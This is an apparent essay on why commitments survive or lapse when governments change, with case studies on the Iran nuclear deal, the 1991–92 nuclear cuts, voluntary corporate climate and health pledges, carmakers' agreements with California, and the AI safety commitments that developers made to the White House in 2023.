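Postponed payments should appeal to a successor government, which will collect them, but may not appeal to the government that signs the deal. In the example, a government that loses office after the first year gets nothing, so one that expects to lose might demand money at the start, which the company was trying to avoid. The model does not include elections, and its result holds only if the government is not too risk-averse.

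Seizure is also a risk in good years. When output is unusually high, the government has more to seize, so the company has to promise the government more in later years to deter seizure. Mobil's contract in Venezuela did nearly the opposite, limiting the company's compensation when oil prices were high.

Some companies have put off spending for these reasons. The working paper describes a Canadian oil-sands project at Cold Lake, which Imperial Oil cancelled in 1981 after oil prices fell and the federal government introduced its National Energy Program. When the project resumed, the company divided it into six stages. "We want to make sure the incentives are still there," an executive explained. Thomas and Worrall also cite Moran's evidence that chemical companies held back investments so that they would have something new to offer when a host government made demands, even where building everything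 at once would have been cheaper. ExxonMobil was similarly cautious in its 2026 memorandum with Venezuela. These examples do not test the theory, since companies also build in stages when they are unsure of demand.

### The trouble with steps that are easy to reverse

A step that a government or firm can easily reverse limits its loss if the other side cheats, but also gives the other side less reason to believe it. Schelling described the essence of commitment as a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice", and a company that can stop after any stage has kept that freedom.

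Suppose a country tells its neighbour that it will give up 100 missiles. It could lock them in a warehouse or cut them up. The neighbour thinks there is an even chance that the country is sincere, in which case it would willingly do either. If it is not sincere, there is a 90 percent chance that it would still store the missiles, but only a 10 percent chance that it would destroy them. After seeing the missiles go into storage, the neighbour should put the probability of sincerity at

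0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 53 percent,

barely more than before. After seeing the country destroy them, it should put the probability at 91 percent.

Storing missiles in a warehouse also lets the country's next government bring them back in a few days. Rebuilding destroyed missiles could take years, whatever that government thinks of its predecessor's promise. A government therefore has reason to store its missiles if it mainly fears the other side's next government, and to destroy them if it mainly fears its own successor.

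A country can compromise by destroying ten missiles at a time and waiting for its neighbour to do the same. This puts only ten missiles at risk at each step and still provides some proof. But if both sides know which batch is the last, they face the problem of the tenth payment again.

### What happens if the successor does nothing?

A conditional commitment takes effect, or lapses, when a stated event occurs. This event, the trigger, might be an inspector's report, a price or another country's decision. A sunset clause ends a promise on a fixed date, while a renewal requirement ends it unless somebody signs again. A snapback clause restores the earlier situation if one side breaks the agreement. New governments are busy, so it matters a good deal which of these results they can get by doing nothing.

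| Device | If nobody acts | What a hostile successor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The promise starts or lapses when the event occurs | Deny that the event has occurred |
| Sunset | The promise ends on a fixed date | Wait |
| Renewal | The promise ends at the next deadline | Refuse to sign |
| Snapback | The earlier situation returns once a party has reported a breach | Report a breach, or refuse to apply the restored terms |

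A vague trigger is nearly useless. Schelling pointed out that if the parties have not defined a limit carefully, both may prefer to pretend that nobody has crossed it, because the penalty would hurt them both. In 1950 the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan announced that countries with especially sound policies would get more aid and others less. But it had not settled how much each country would otherwise have received, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether it had rewarded or punished anyone.

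A very large penalty can also fail. Schelling recommended small cuts in aid for small misuses, since a donor may not have the nerve to cut off everything. Cutting off everything also uses up the donor's leverage. In 1962 Sri Lanka nationalized American oil companies' facilities, and the following year the United States suspended aid under the Hickenlooper Amendment. According to Thomas and Worrall, Sri Lanka then took over virtually all the other petroleum marketing facilities because it had nothing further to lose.

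Sunset clauses and renewals give later voters a say, which is a democratic advantage. But they also give a staged bargain an end date, which causes problems.

### The Iran nuclear agreement

The 2015 agreement to limit Iran's nuclear programme used nearly all these devices. It followed a smaller practice bargain of the kind Schelling recommended. Under an interim deal reached in November 2013, Iran stopped enriching uranium to 20 percent and began diluting or converting its existing stock of it. In return, Iran recovered $4.2 billion of its frozen money in instalments, some of which depended on inspectors confirming its progress.

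In July 2015 Iran reached the full agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. The main stages were these:

| Date | Iran's part | The other side's part |
|---|---|---|
| January 2016 | Most of its enriched uranium has left the country, about two-thirds of its centrifuges are in storage or otherwise out of use, and concrete fills the core of a reactor | The UN and the European Union lift many sanctions, and the American president waives others |
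| October 2023 | Iran seeks ratification of stricter inspections | The American administration asks Congress to repeal the sanctions it has been waiving |
| October 2025 | Some limits on Iran continue | The UN closes the matter, and the power to restore its sanctions expires |

Some of Iran's early steps under the 2015 nuclear deal were hard to reverse, particularly giving up enriched uranium and filling a reactor core with concrete. Reinstalling the centrifuges it had put in storage was easier. America's early steps were easier still to reverse, because the sanctions laws stayed on the books and the president had to renew the waivers every few months. The United States did not have to make a lasting concession until 2023, two presidential elections after the deal.

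Barack Obama did not submit the nuclear agreement with Iran to the Senate as a treaty, and in March 2015, during the talks, 47 Republican senators wrote to Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen". Donald Trump renewed the sanctions waivers for about a year after taking office in January 2017. On 8 May 2018 he announced that the United States was leaving the agreement and would restore its sanctions, although international inspectors had repeatedly found Iran within the agreement's main limits.

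Postponing part of Iran's reward had given Iran a reason to keep its promises. It gave the United States no such reason, because by 2018 the country had already obtained the parts of the bargain that Iran could not quickly take back. In Thomas and Worrall's model, only the government can seize what belongs to the other side. In the Iran deal, both sides could defect, and the schedule restrained Iran much more than the United States.

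Iran waited a year after the United States left the nuclear deal before it responded. From May 2019 to January 2020, it announced five reductions in its compliance with the deal, roughly two months apart, and offered to reverse them if it received the promised economic benefits. Schelling had described this tactic, in which someone who faces a single large penalty can break a rule by degrees so that no one act is dramatic enough to trigger the penalty.

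### What Total and Boeing had at stake

The French company Total signed a contract in July 2017 to develop part of South Pars, a gas field in the Persian Gulf. It held 50.1 percent of the project, and its share of the first phase was about $1 billion. When Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear agreement ten months later, Total said that it had spent less than €40 million, or under 5 percent of that share. It asked for a waiver from American sanctions, did not get one, and had left by August 2018. Total could hardly have defied the sanctions, since American banks took part in more than 90 percent of its financing.

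Total escaped partly through good timing. A large gas project requires little spending during its first months of design and tendering. Had the withdrawal come three years later, the company could have had half-built platforms in the sea.

Boeing agreed in December 2016 to sell Iran Air 80 aircraft, with a list price of $16.6 billion, and the following April it made a deal for 30 more with another Iranian airline. The sales depended on licences from the US Treasury, which revoked them after the United States withdrew from the nuclear deal. Boeing had not delivered any aircraft by then. It lost the prospect of very large sales, but it could sell the aircraft to other airlines, so it had little at stake that Iran or Washington could use against it. Its European rival Airbus had delivered three aircraft from an order of about a hundred, and Iran Air kept them.

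Waiting was sensible for each company and kept its losses small, but the companies' combined caution may have weakened the Iran nuclear agreement by leaving it with fewer defenders. If a factory had already been building dozens of jets for Iran when Trump pulled out, American workers and members of Congress would have had a reason to object. In Iran, the trade and investment that the agreement's supporters had promised arrived slowly, partly because foreign banks feared what the United States would do next.

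### Snapback in September 2025

Any permanent member of the Security Council can ordinarily veto UN sanctions. But under the snapback procedure in the Iran nuclear agreement, described in the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*, the old sanctions return 30 days after a participant reports "significant non-performance" unless the Council votes to continue the relief. Russia or China could therefore veto continued relief but not the return of the sanctions.

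Britain, France and Germany started the procedure for restoring UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025. By then, Iran had 48 times as much enriched uranium as the nuclear agreement allowed, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *E3 joint statement on Iran* (2025). A resolution to continue sanctions relief failed on 19 September, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. Six earlier resolutions came back into force on 27 September.

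The expiry date strongly influenced the timing. The three governments' power to restore sanctions was set to expire permanently in October, according to the Arms Control Association's *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran*. In July they had offered to extend it once if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its inspection duties and dealt with its highly enriched uranium, but Iran did not accept those terms. Iran had some reason to stall until the deadline, and the Europeans had reason to act before it. The company and the government face similar incentives as they approach the last stretch of road.

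The Trump administration had tried to use snapback in 2020, two years after it left the agreement. Most of the Council refused to accept that a country could leave and still use snapback. In 2025 Iran cited this as a precedent. It argued that UN officials had declined to restore sanctions in 2020 because the Council was divided, and that the Council was divided again (Iran International's *E3 says Iran left no choice but to reimpose UN sanctions* (2025)). China's delegate blamed the whole crisis on the American withdrawal. The agreement had no comparable penalty for the United States, and Iran could respond to the withdrawal only by doing less of what it had promised.

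Russia and China say that the European move was invalid and that the sanctions ended for good on 18 October 2025. They could not stop the sanctions from returning, but they have obstructed enforcement. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran sanctions* (2026) reports that the sanctions committee has no chair and cannot work, and that the two countries rejected all eight experts the UN proposed in April to monitor compliance. On 17 September 2026 they vetoed an extension of the expert panel's mandate, although 11 of the 15 members supported it. Britain insists that the sanctions still bind every country. France has said it will look for ways to enforce them, and one possibility is a monitoring team outside the UN, like the one several governments set up after Russia ended expert monitoring of North Korea in 2024 (The Siasat Daily, *Russia, China veto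 UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions*, 2026).

The return of sanctions has not brought Iran back within its nuclear limits either. Inspectors have been unable to check its enriched uranium since Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, three months before snapback took effect. Once the sanctions returned, Iran also moved to suspend a recent deal with the inspectors, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. The war makes it impossible to say how well the penalty would have worked alone, but after using snapback, the Europeans could not threaten it again.

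### The nuclear cuts of 1991–92

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced large cuts in America's tactical nuclear weapons without waiting for a treaty. These are shorter-range weapons for use on a battlefield or at sea. Bush promised to eliminate all the ground-launched ones, take nuclear weapons off surface ships and attack submarines, and cut the stock of nuclear bombs by about two-thirds. Eight days later the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, made a similar promise. The Soviet Union collapsed that December, and within weeks Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, repeated Gorbachev's pledge and slightly enlarged it.

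In *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, Sokov and Potter explain why the American and Soviet governments hurried. Army officers and officials had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August 1991, and both governments worried about who would control Soviet weapons if the country broke apart. A nationalist movement in Azerbaijan had already tried to seize some. A treaty could have taken years to negotiate.

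The pledges outlived the governments that made them. The United States finished its cuts in 2003, five years later than planned, under the second president after George H. W. Bush. Russia missed its deadline of 2000. In 2004 Russian diplomats said that it had cut Soviet tactical weapons by 75 percent and was almost done. Six months later the foreign ministry said that Russia did not consider itself bound by the pledge, which it called a gesture of goodwill. Sokov and Potter think that Russia nevertheless completed the cuts, probably two or three years after that statement. By their count, the two countries together eliminated at least 25,000 tactical weapons, a larger reduction than any treaty has achieved.

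Both governments had their own reasons to get rid of the weapons. They feared that the Soviet Union would lose control of its weapons, the Cold War was ending, and both hoped to save money. Bush's military chiefs had proposed going further than he did. If Gorbachev had not replied, the United States would still have got rid of weapons it no longer much wanted. The Red Cross donors, by contrast, would each lose a million dollars if the other cheated. The pledges of 1991–92 are therefore weak evidence that informal promises survive when keeping them goes against a government's interests.

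Outsiders could not verify how much Russia had cut, because the pledges stated the cuts as proportions and neither country said how many weapons it had at the start. A 75 percent cut from 22,000, one unofficial estimate of the Soviet stockpile, would leave 5,500 weapons, while the same cut from 15,000 would leave 3,750. In 2007 a Russian general claimed that the pledges had required only a 64 percent cut and that Russia had exceeded it, but outsiders could not check that either. From 1997 the two sides exchanged some percentages through a NATO council, but they stopped after the Kosovo war in 1999.

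The two countries also disagreed about what they had promised. Both had said that some warheads from ships would go into "central storage". The Americans took this to mean somewhere far from the ships, while the Russians took it to mean any depot run by the department in charge of nuclear weapons, including depots at naval bases. The same general said that Russia no longer kept tactical nuclear weapons on ships and submarines, but could put them back if necessary. Storing warheads near the ships is very easy to reverse, so dismantling them, as the two countries did with some, has been a more reliable form of disarmament.

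Gorbachev had proposed talks on a binding treaty with inspections, but the United States was not ready for them, and he soon left office. Compliance has remained an issue. Russia's foreign ministry said in 2018 that the initiatives "remain fully relevant", fourteen years after disowning them, and the U.S. Department of State (2023) still included a section on them in its annual report on other countries' compliance with arms control commitments.

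Later American presidents also tried the method. In 2001 George W. Bush proposed that the United States and Russia make deep cuts in their nuclear arsenals without a formal agreement, but Vladimir Putin wanted something legally binding, and they settled on a very short treaty. In 2013 Barack Obama suggested a joint declaration to reduce the limit on long-range warheads by about a third, which would have avoided a vote in the Senate. Russia wanted to discuss missile defence and long-range conventional weapons as well, and turned him down.

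## Do companies keep voluntary pledges when the government that wanted them leaves?

A voluntary pledge is a public promise by a firm that no law or contract obliges it to make, such as the safety promises that AI developers gave the White House in 2023. Like the nuclear pledges of 1991–92, it may cover something the promisor wanted to do anyway. If the pledge costs the firm significant money, the firm usually has another reason for making it, often a regulatory threat, which is the prospect that government will impose rules if firms do not act voluntarily. An election can suddenly remove that threat.

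### What a threat is worth

Suppose a firm has pledged to cut its pollution, at a cost of v. If it did nothing, the government might pass a law that would cost it r, and the probability of this is p. The firm keeps its pledge if

v ≤ p·r.

Suppose a pledge costs a firm 6, and the law it would prevent would cost the firm 20. If the government has a 0.4 chance of passing the law, the firm faces an expected cost of 8, so it does better by spending 6 on the pledge. If a party that dislikes regulation then wins an election and the chance falls to 0.1, the expected cost is only 2, and the firm drops the pledge, even if the new government never attacks it or knows it exists. The pledge is worth keeping only while the chance of the law passing is above 0.3.

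This reasoning follows *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997) by the economists Segerson and Miceli, who developed the work in a much-cited article, *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). They ask whether a regulator and a polluter will reach an agreement when failing to do so may lead to a law. They find that with a single firm, there is always an agreement that benefits both sides, but the amount of pollution it prevents depends on how likely the law is.

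Suppose a law would make a firm prevent 10 units of pollution at a cost of 2 each, but the firm could do it for 1 each if it chose its own methods. If the law has a 40% chance of passing, the regulator can expect 4 units from it, and the firm will spend up to 8 to avoid it. Both are better off with any agreement between 4 and 8 units. If the chance falls to 10%, that range shrinks to between 1 and 2 units. The two sides can still agree, so a firm that pledged 6 units under the old government may offer the new one 2 instead of abandoning the pledge.

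A strong enough threat can produce the ideal amount of pollution control, though Segerson and Miceli add that it may not. In the example, the firm would accept all 10 units once p reached 0.5, but a regulator that expected only 5 units from the law might settle for fewer than 10.

Agreement is harder to reach when many firms are involved, because each would like to do nothing and still avoid the law, which it can if the others do enough to satisfy the government.

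Economists disagree about how often a real threat of regulation lies behind a voluntary agreement. *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* (Segerson, 2018) cites several scholars who think voluntary approaches work best when that threat is strong. But *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) suggests that governments may turn to such agreements because political opposition has made a tax impossible. In that case the threat was weak from the start, so the firm would have promised little and a change of government would make little difference.

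### Customers, other governments and equipment

After the government that wanted a pledge leaves office, a firm may still keep it because customers like it, staff would be angry if it stopped, investors expect the old rules to return, or another government is threatening to regulate. A firm that has already bought cleaner equipment to meet its commitment also saves little by dropping the pledge.

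| Situation | Cost still to pay | Benefit of keeping the pledge | Does the firm keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old government, p is 0.4 | 6 | 8 | Yes |
| New government, p is 0.1 | 6 | 2 | No |
| New government, but breaking the pledge would lose the firm customers and staff worth 3 | 6 | 5 | No |
| New government, but a state has an even chance of passing its own law, which would cost the firm 10 | 6 | 7 | Yes |
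| New government, but the firm has already spent 5 of the 6 | 1 | 2 | Yes |

A government that expects to lose office can try to make firms buy equipment before it goes, because the equipment will still be there after the election. Glazer and Lave (1995), in *Regulation by Prices and by Command*, use this to explain why governments so often order firms to install something when economists would prefer a tax on pollution. Suppose a device costs $1,000 and prevents 100 units of pollution a year for ten years. Ignoring interest, a tax of $1 a unit would persuade a firm to install it if the tax lasted all ten years. If the firm expects the next government to abolish the tax after one year, the tax would have to be $10 a unit. At that rate the firm would also spend up to $10 a unit to prevent other pollution that might do only $1 of harm a unit. Ordering the firm to install the device avoids this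 waste.

A new government can also make a pledge more expensive to keep by investigating firms that honour it or refusing them contracts, as American contractors with diversity goals feared in 2025. Firms can then abandon a pledge even if the threat of regulation is unchanged.

### Refusing to invest

So far p has depended on who wins the election, but an industry can lower it too. Suppose a rule on car emissions would bring the public benefits worth 30. If carmakers have already developed clean engines, they can obey it cheaply. If none has, enforcing the rule would mean banning the sale of new cars, at a cost of 100 to the public in closed factories and lost jobs, so no sensible government would enforce it. The carmakers can foresee this, so they don't develop the engines.

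Gersbach and Glazer, in *Markets and regulatory hold-up problems*, compare this to hold-up, with the firms now taking advantage of the government. Glazer (2021), in *Commitment Problems in Government*, observes that the penalty is hard to believe because it is so harsh, as when Schelling's donor threatens to cut off all aid.

The Clean Air Act amendments of 1970 required American carmakers to cut emissions by 90 percent by 1975, which nobody then knew how to do. *Self-Financing Environmental Mechanisms* (Breitscheidel and Gersbach, 2005) reports that the government repeatedly delayed the standards, and that Congress weakened and postponed them in 1977 after the industry claimed the standards would shut factories. A change of party doesn't explain the retreat very well, since Richard Nixon, a Republican, signed the 1970 law and Jimmy Carter, a Democrat, signed the weaker one. The standards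 still eventually forced carmakers to fit catalytic converters.

A regulator can escape the trap if somebody outside the industry is willing to invest. In the 1950s carmakers said that smog in southern California needed more research, but did little of it. In 1955 they agreed to share any patents on emissions equipment without charge, so no carmaker could profit from inventing something the others lacked. Glazer describes how California responded in 1963 with a law requiring emission controls one year after the state certified two practical, affordable devices. The law gave independent equipment makers a reason to invent them. In 1964 the carmakers announced that they would install their own controls.

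Breitscheidel and Gersbach propose another solution, in which a firm that stays dirty pays a tax directly to a rival that has cleaned up. Suppose cleaning up costs 6 and the tax is 7. If the rival stays dirty, a firm that cleans up spends 6 and receives 7. If the rival cleans up, the firm can spend 6 to do the same or pay 7 in tax. It should clean up in either case, and when both firms do, neither pays the tax. But where two firms compete mainly on price, the scheme gets only one of them to clean up.

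Gersbach and Glazer find that tradeable pollution permits can also solve the problem. All firms may invest even if they never trade a permit, so a lack of trading can be a sign that the policy has worked.

An approaching election gives firms more reason to wait. After a two-year delay, the government may have changed, and if it hasn't, the lack of progress still makes the rule harder to enforce.

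### England's Responsibility Deal

In March 2011 Britain's Conservative-Liberal Democrat coalition launched the Public Health Responsibility Deal for England. Companies and other organisations signed pledges on food, alcohol, physical activity and health at work. *Comparative institutional analysis for public health* records that Andrew Lansley, the health secretary, said the deal would bring "more progress, more quickly, with less cost than legislation". By early 2015, 781 organisations had joined.

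Researchers at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine evaluated the scheme, partly to find out whether the signatories were doing anything new. Knai, Petticrew and colleagues (2018) bring the results together in *The Public Health Responsibility Deal*.

| Area | Share of actions that the Deal probably or possibly brought about |
|---|---|
| Food | 26% |
| Physical activity | 15% |
| Alcohol | 11% |
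| Health at work | 7% |

Most of the other pledges were to do things that the organisations already did or would have done anyway. One businessperson told the researchers that this was true of 99 percent of the pledges.

Knai, Petticrew and colleagues (2015), in *Getting England to be more physically active*, explain how they reached such figures. Each organisation was supposed to file a plan, and pairs of researchers judged whether the actions in it were new. They would credit the Deal with a promise to start a cycling scheme by the end of 2013, but not with a gym benefit that had existed for years. They had no comparison group, so the figures are judgments rather than measurements. But the researchers accepted what the organisations wrote, which if anything made the Deal look more effective than it was.

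Signatories also preferred easy promises. Of the 155 organisations that signed a pledge on exercise guidelines, 62 percent planned to publicise the guidelines. Of the 107 that signed a pledge on exercise in the community, none chose the option of opening their facilities at weekends.

The companies had largely written the pledges themselves. Industry representatives held 16 of the 21 places on the group that oversaw the Deal, and 11 of 15 on its alcohol network. Six health organisations, including the British Medical Association, refused to sign the alcohol pledges. *Public-private partnerships and the politics of alcohol policy in England* reports that they refused partly because nobody had made clear what would happen to a company that broke its pledge. In practice there were no sanctions. Some food companies said they would prefer a law, because it would bind their competitors too. *Food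 Reformulation, Responsive Regulation, and “Regulatory Scaffolding”* reports that a number of large companies never joined the main salt pledge.

In interviews, businesses said they had joined to meet their social responsibility goals and improve their reputations, and to a lesser extent to stave off regulation. Most had promised very little in response to the threat of regulation.

The Conservatives won a majority in May 2015 and governed without the Liberal Democrats. Footprint's *RIP Responsibility Deal?*, citing the *Sunday Times*, reported that there had been no Deal meetings since the election and that the government was winding the Deal down. That December, a *Daily Mail* article reposted in The Low Carb Diabetic's *Shelved* (2015) reported that ministers had "paused" it.

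The election does little to explain this outcome. David Cameron was prime minister before and after it, and Lansley had left the health department in 2012. The Deal was in trouble before the vote. The Grocer, a trade magazine, complained around that time that the published information on companies' progress was a year old, and that the health department was already exploring a sugar tax. Poor results and bad publicity probably did more to end the scheme than the Liberal Democrats' departure.

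According to Footprint, the companies kept working on their pledges after the government lost interest, and the industry's trade body wanted the government to renew the scheme. The formula predicts this when v is close to zero, because a firm will keep a free pledge under any government.

The threat of regulation had also grown. In 2016 the government announced a tax on sugary drinks, which was central to its childhood obesity strategy, according to the Institute for Government. To avoid paying the tax, many manufacturers cut the sugar in their drinks before it took effect in 2018. This took more effort than most of what they had promised under the Deal.

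### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance began in 2021 under the United Nations Environment Programme. Its members promised to cut the emissions linked to their lending and investments to net zero by 2050. Joe Biden's administration encouraged such commitments, but no American law required them. At its peak the alliance had nearly 150 members, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025).

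Donald Trump won the presidential election on 5 November 2024. Goldman Sachs left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance on 6 December, and by 7 January 2025 Wells Fargo, Citigroup, Bank of America, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan had all followed. Trump did not take office until 20 January, so the six banks were reacting to what they expected him to do.

Canadian banks left next, followed by banks further abroad (ESG Dive, 2025). In April the alliance gave its members more flexibility in setting climate targets (Argus Media, *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative*, 2025). In August it asked them to vote on whether to end membership and only publish guidance. They voted for the change, and the alliance shut down on 3 October 2025.

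The timing suggests that the election mattered, but more because it made the pledge riskier to keep than because it removed a threat of regulation. Some American lawmakers alleged that membership in the Net-Zero Banking Alliance broke antitrust law, which forbids competitors to act together in ways that restrict trade (Insurance Journal's *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members* (2025)). An agreement among banks to lend less to oil companies could look like a boycott.

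This pressure began before the election. In October 2022, 19 state attorneys general opened an investigation of the same six banks. A sister alliance for insurers lost many of its largest members in 2023, while Biden was president, after Republican attorneys general questioned whether the alliance was legal. Trump's victory meant that people who shared this view would soon control federal enforcement as well.

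A bank could leave the alliance and keep its own climate targets. Suppose the targets cost a bank 1 a year and bring it goodwill worth 3 from customers and investors. If membership of the alliance also carries a 10 percent chance of a legal bill of 50, the bank's expected cost rises to 6, more than the goodwill is worth, and it should leave. If it keeps the same targets on its own, it is no longer acting together with its competitors, so its cost returns to about 1 and the targets are still worth having.

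Sierra Club's *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets* reports that in early 2025 Wells Fargo dropped its climate goals for 2030 and 2050, while the other five large American banks kept theirs. Singapore's three main banks also kept their climate plans after the banks' climate alliance closed, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Regulators, industry groups may need to fill gap left by closure of* (2025).

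A bank can easily keep a stated target without acting on it, though. The Sierra Club, which campaigns against fossil fuels, had already judged the American banks' targets too weak to meet global climate goals, and it says the banks continued to finance new fossil fuel projects. Without the alliance, no outside body sets minimum terms for the targets or notices when a bank relaxes them.

The Net Zero Asset Managers initiative, a similar group for fund managers, survived by weakening its membership terms. It suspended its work in January 2025 after BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, left. In October it dropped the requirement that members commit to net zero by 2050, citing "jurisdictional realities" (Bloomberg, *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals*, 2025).

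### The carmakers' agreements with California

California has long had special permission under federal law to set its own limits on car emissions, and other states may copy them. In July 2019, as the first Trump administration prepared to weaken the national limits and take away California's permission, Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen reached a deal with the state. They agreed to keep reducing greenhouse gas emissions from their new cars every year until model year 2026, whatever the national rules required. In August 2020 the four companies and Volvo signed final agreements.

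CalMatters (2020) reports that California gave the carmakers an extra year and more flexibility to meet its targets in return for their commitments. Without a deal, they might have faced stricter rules if the state had won its court case against the federal government. The agreements would hold whichever side won, as Courthouse News noted, so the companies could plan their cars without waiting for a ruling.

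Federal officials were as hostile to these agreements as they later were to the banks' alliance. In September 2019 the Justice Department began an antitrust investigation of the first four carmakers. It closed the case in February 2020 without taking action, and the companies went on to sign. It may have helped the carmakers that they had not formally promised each other anything. Each made its own agreement with the state, according to the California Air Resources Board's *Framework Agreements on Clean Cars*.

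Other carmakers followed the federal government, and the 2020 election plainly affected their position. In October 2019 General Motors, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler sided with the Trump administration in the court case over California's powers. General Motors withdrew within weeks of Biden's victory in November 2020, and the other two withdrew early in 2021.

The Biden administration restored California's permission in March 2022. When several states sued to overturn this, Ford, BMW, Honda, Volkswagen and Volvo supported California, according to the Office of the Governor of California's *ICYMI* (2022). They had a commercial reason to do so, since they were already meeting California's terms and a victory for the suing states would have helped competitors that were not. In 2024 Stellantis, which now included Fiat Chrysler, signed an agreement too.

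After Trump returned to office, Congress passed measures cancelling the federal permission for California's newer car rules, and he signed them in June 2025. In July his administration proposed repealing the national greenhouse gas limits for vehicles. The agreements remained in force, however, and Reynolds (2025), in *Six Automakers Still Bound by California Emission Laws*, reported in August that all six companies still had to cut emissions by 3.7 percent a year through at least model year 2026.

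The California Air Resources Board's more recent *Drive Forward Leaders* list hints at where the companies now stand. It names the manufacturers that had certified their remaining 2026 cars to an older set of state standards by March 2026. Honda, BMW, Volkswagen and Volvo are on it, but Ford and Stellantis are not. The list does not cover the 2019–20 agreements, so a company's absence is not evidence that it broke one. General Motors and Toyota are on the list even though they never signed those agreements.

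The agreements have lasted through two changes of president, but California's government, which wanted them, has stayed in place. Gavin Newsom became governor in January 2019, six months before the first deal, and Democrats have controlled the state legislature throughout. A carmaker that abandoned its agreement would still have had to deal with the same regulator, in the state with the most new-car sales. The Office of the Governor of California counted 17 states that had chosen to adopt California's standards. This resembles the row of the table in which companies keep a pledge because of a state's threat after the national threat has faded.

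Keeping the promise was also easier than it looks. In December 2021 the Biden administration set national limits for model years 2023 to 2026 that were stricter than the agreements, so federal law required the cuts anyway for much of the period. By the time Trump returned to office, the companies had designed most of their 2026 cars and equipped the factories to build them. A promise about 2030 cars would have been a harder test of the companies' commitment.

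In 2023 the largest truck makers promised to follow California's future emissions rules even if the state lost its authority to impose them. In August 2025, after the Justice Department told them to stop complying, four of them sued California to get out of the agreement.

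## What has become of AI developers' pledges to the White House?

The carmakers' agreements lasted partly because the state government that had asked for them stayed in office. AI developers made their best-known safety promises to the White House. President Biden obtained the first of these and left office eighteen months later. His successor, Donald Trump, had already vowed to repeal Biden's executive order on AI.

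### The eight promises of 2023

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to a set of safeguards. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists the eight that joined that September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple became the sixteenth company to join in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

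The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* is three pages long and contains eight promises, some of which are much easier to check than others.

| Promise | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| Test models for dangers, partly with outside experts | The results, if the company publishes them |
| Work toward sharing information about risks with other companies and governments | Whether the company belongs to a forum, but not what it shares there |
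| Protect unreleased model weights from theft | Very little |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | Whether a reward scheme exists and covers AI |
| Help people recognise AI-made sound and images | Whether the company's output carries a mark |
| Publish reports on what new models can do and where they fail | Whether a report appeared |
| Give priority to research on harms such as bias and loss of privacy | The research, but not its priority |
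| Use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change | Almost any project would count |

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. A company that protects them well has good reason to keep its methods secret, so the promise to protect them is hard to verify even when a company keeps it. The promise to "work toward" sharing information resembles Schelling's example of a country that will stimulate exports "as much as possible". Companies made a firmer promise to report on every significant new model within the text's scope, including the safety tests they had run and the model's main limitations.

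On the day the commitments were announced, the Associated Press reported in Fortune (2023) that some of them called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The White House never specified who would do either.

The promises also covered only some models. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, note that the July version applied to models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and the industry's other best models at the time. The September version applied to models more powerful than any the same company had already produced.

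Suppose one company's best model scores 80 on some test of ability and another's scores 40. The September wording would not cover a cheaper model scoring 75 if the first company released one, but it would cover a model scoring 45 released by the second, although that model is much less capable and probably less dangerous.

In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, explaining that the model was not at the frontier. GPT-4.1 was stronger than GPT-4, which the July 2023 pledge names, but on many tests it was weaker than other models OpenAI already offered. The pledge covered GPT-4.1 if "current" in its text means July 2023, but probably did not if it means the day of release, and nobody was responsible for deciding which reading was right.

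### A pledge that ends when regulation begins

The 2023 text has no expiry date. The companies "intend" their promises to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". In September 2023 the White House called the commitments a "bridge to government action" and said it was preparing an executive order and would seek bipartisan legislation.

In October 2023, Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the largest AI models to tell the government about their safety tests. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make those reports routine, but it never finished the rule, and Congress passed no general law on AI safety. Trump revoked the order on the day he returned to office. The revocation did not undo the companies' commitments, as Wang and colleagues note, because only the companies could withdraw them.

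By its own terms, the pledge is still in effect, because nothing at the federal level has met the condition for ending it and nobody has to renew it. A government that dislikes regulation therefore keeps the pledge in effect on paper by doing nothing, but it also removes the threat of regulation, which was one of the companies' reasons for honoring the pledge.

| What the next government does | Does the 2023 pledge end? | What then holds the companies to safe conduct |
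|---|---|---|
| Passes a strict law on the same issues | Yes | The law |
| Passes a weak law on the same issues | Probably | Little, since the law asks for less than the pledge did |
| Passes nothing but threatens to | No | The pledge and the threat |
| Revokes the order and passes nothing | No | The pledge, customers, staff and other governments |

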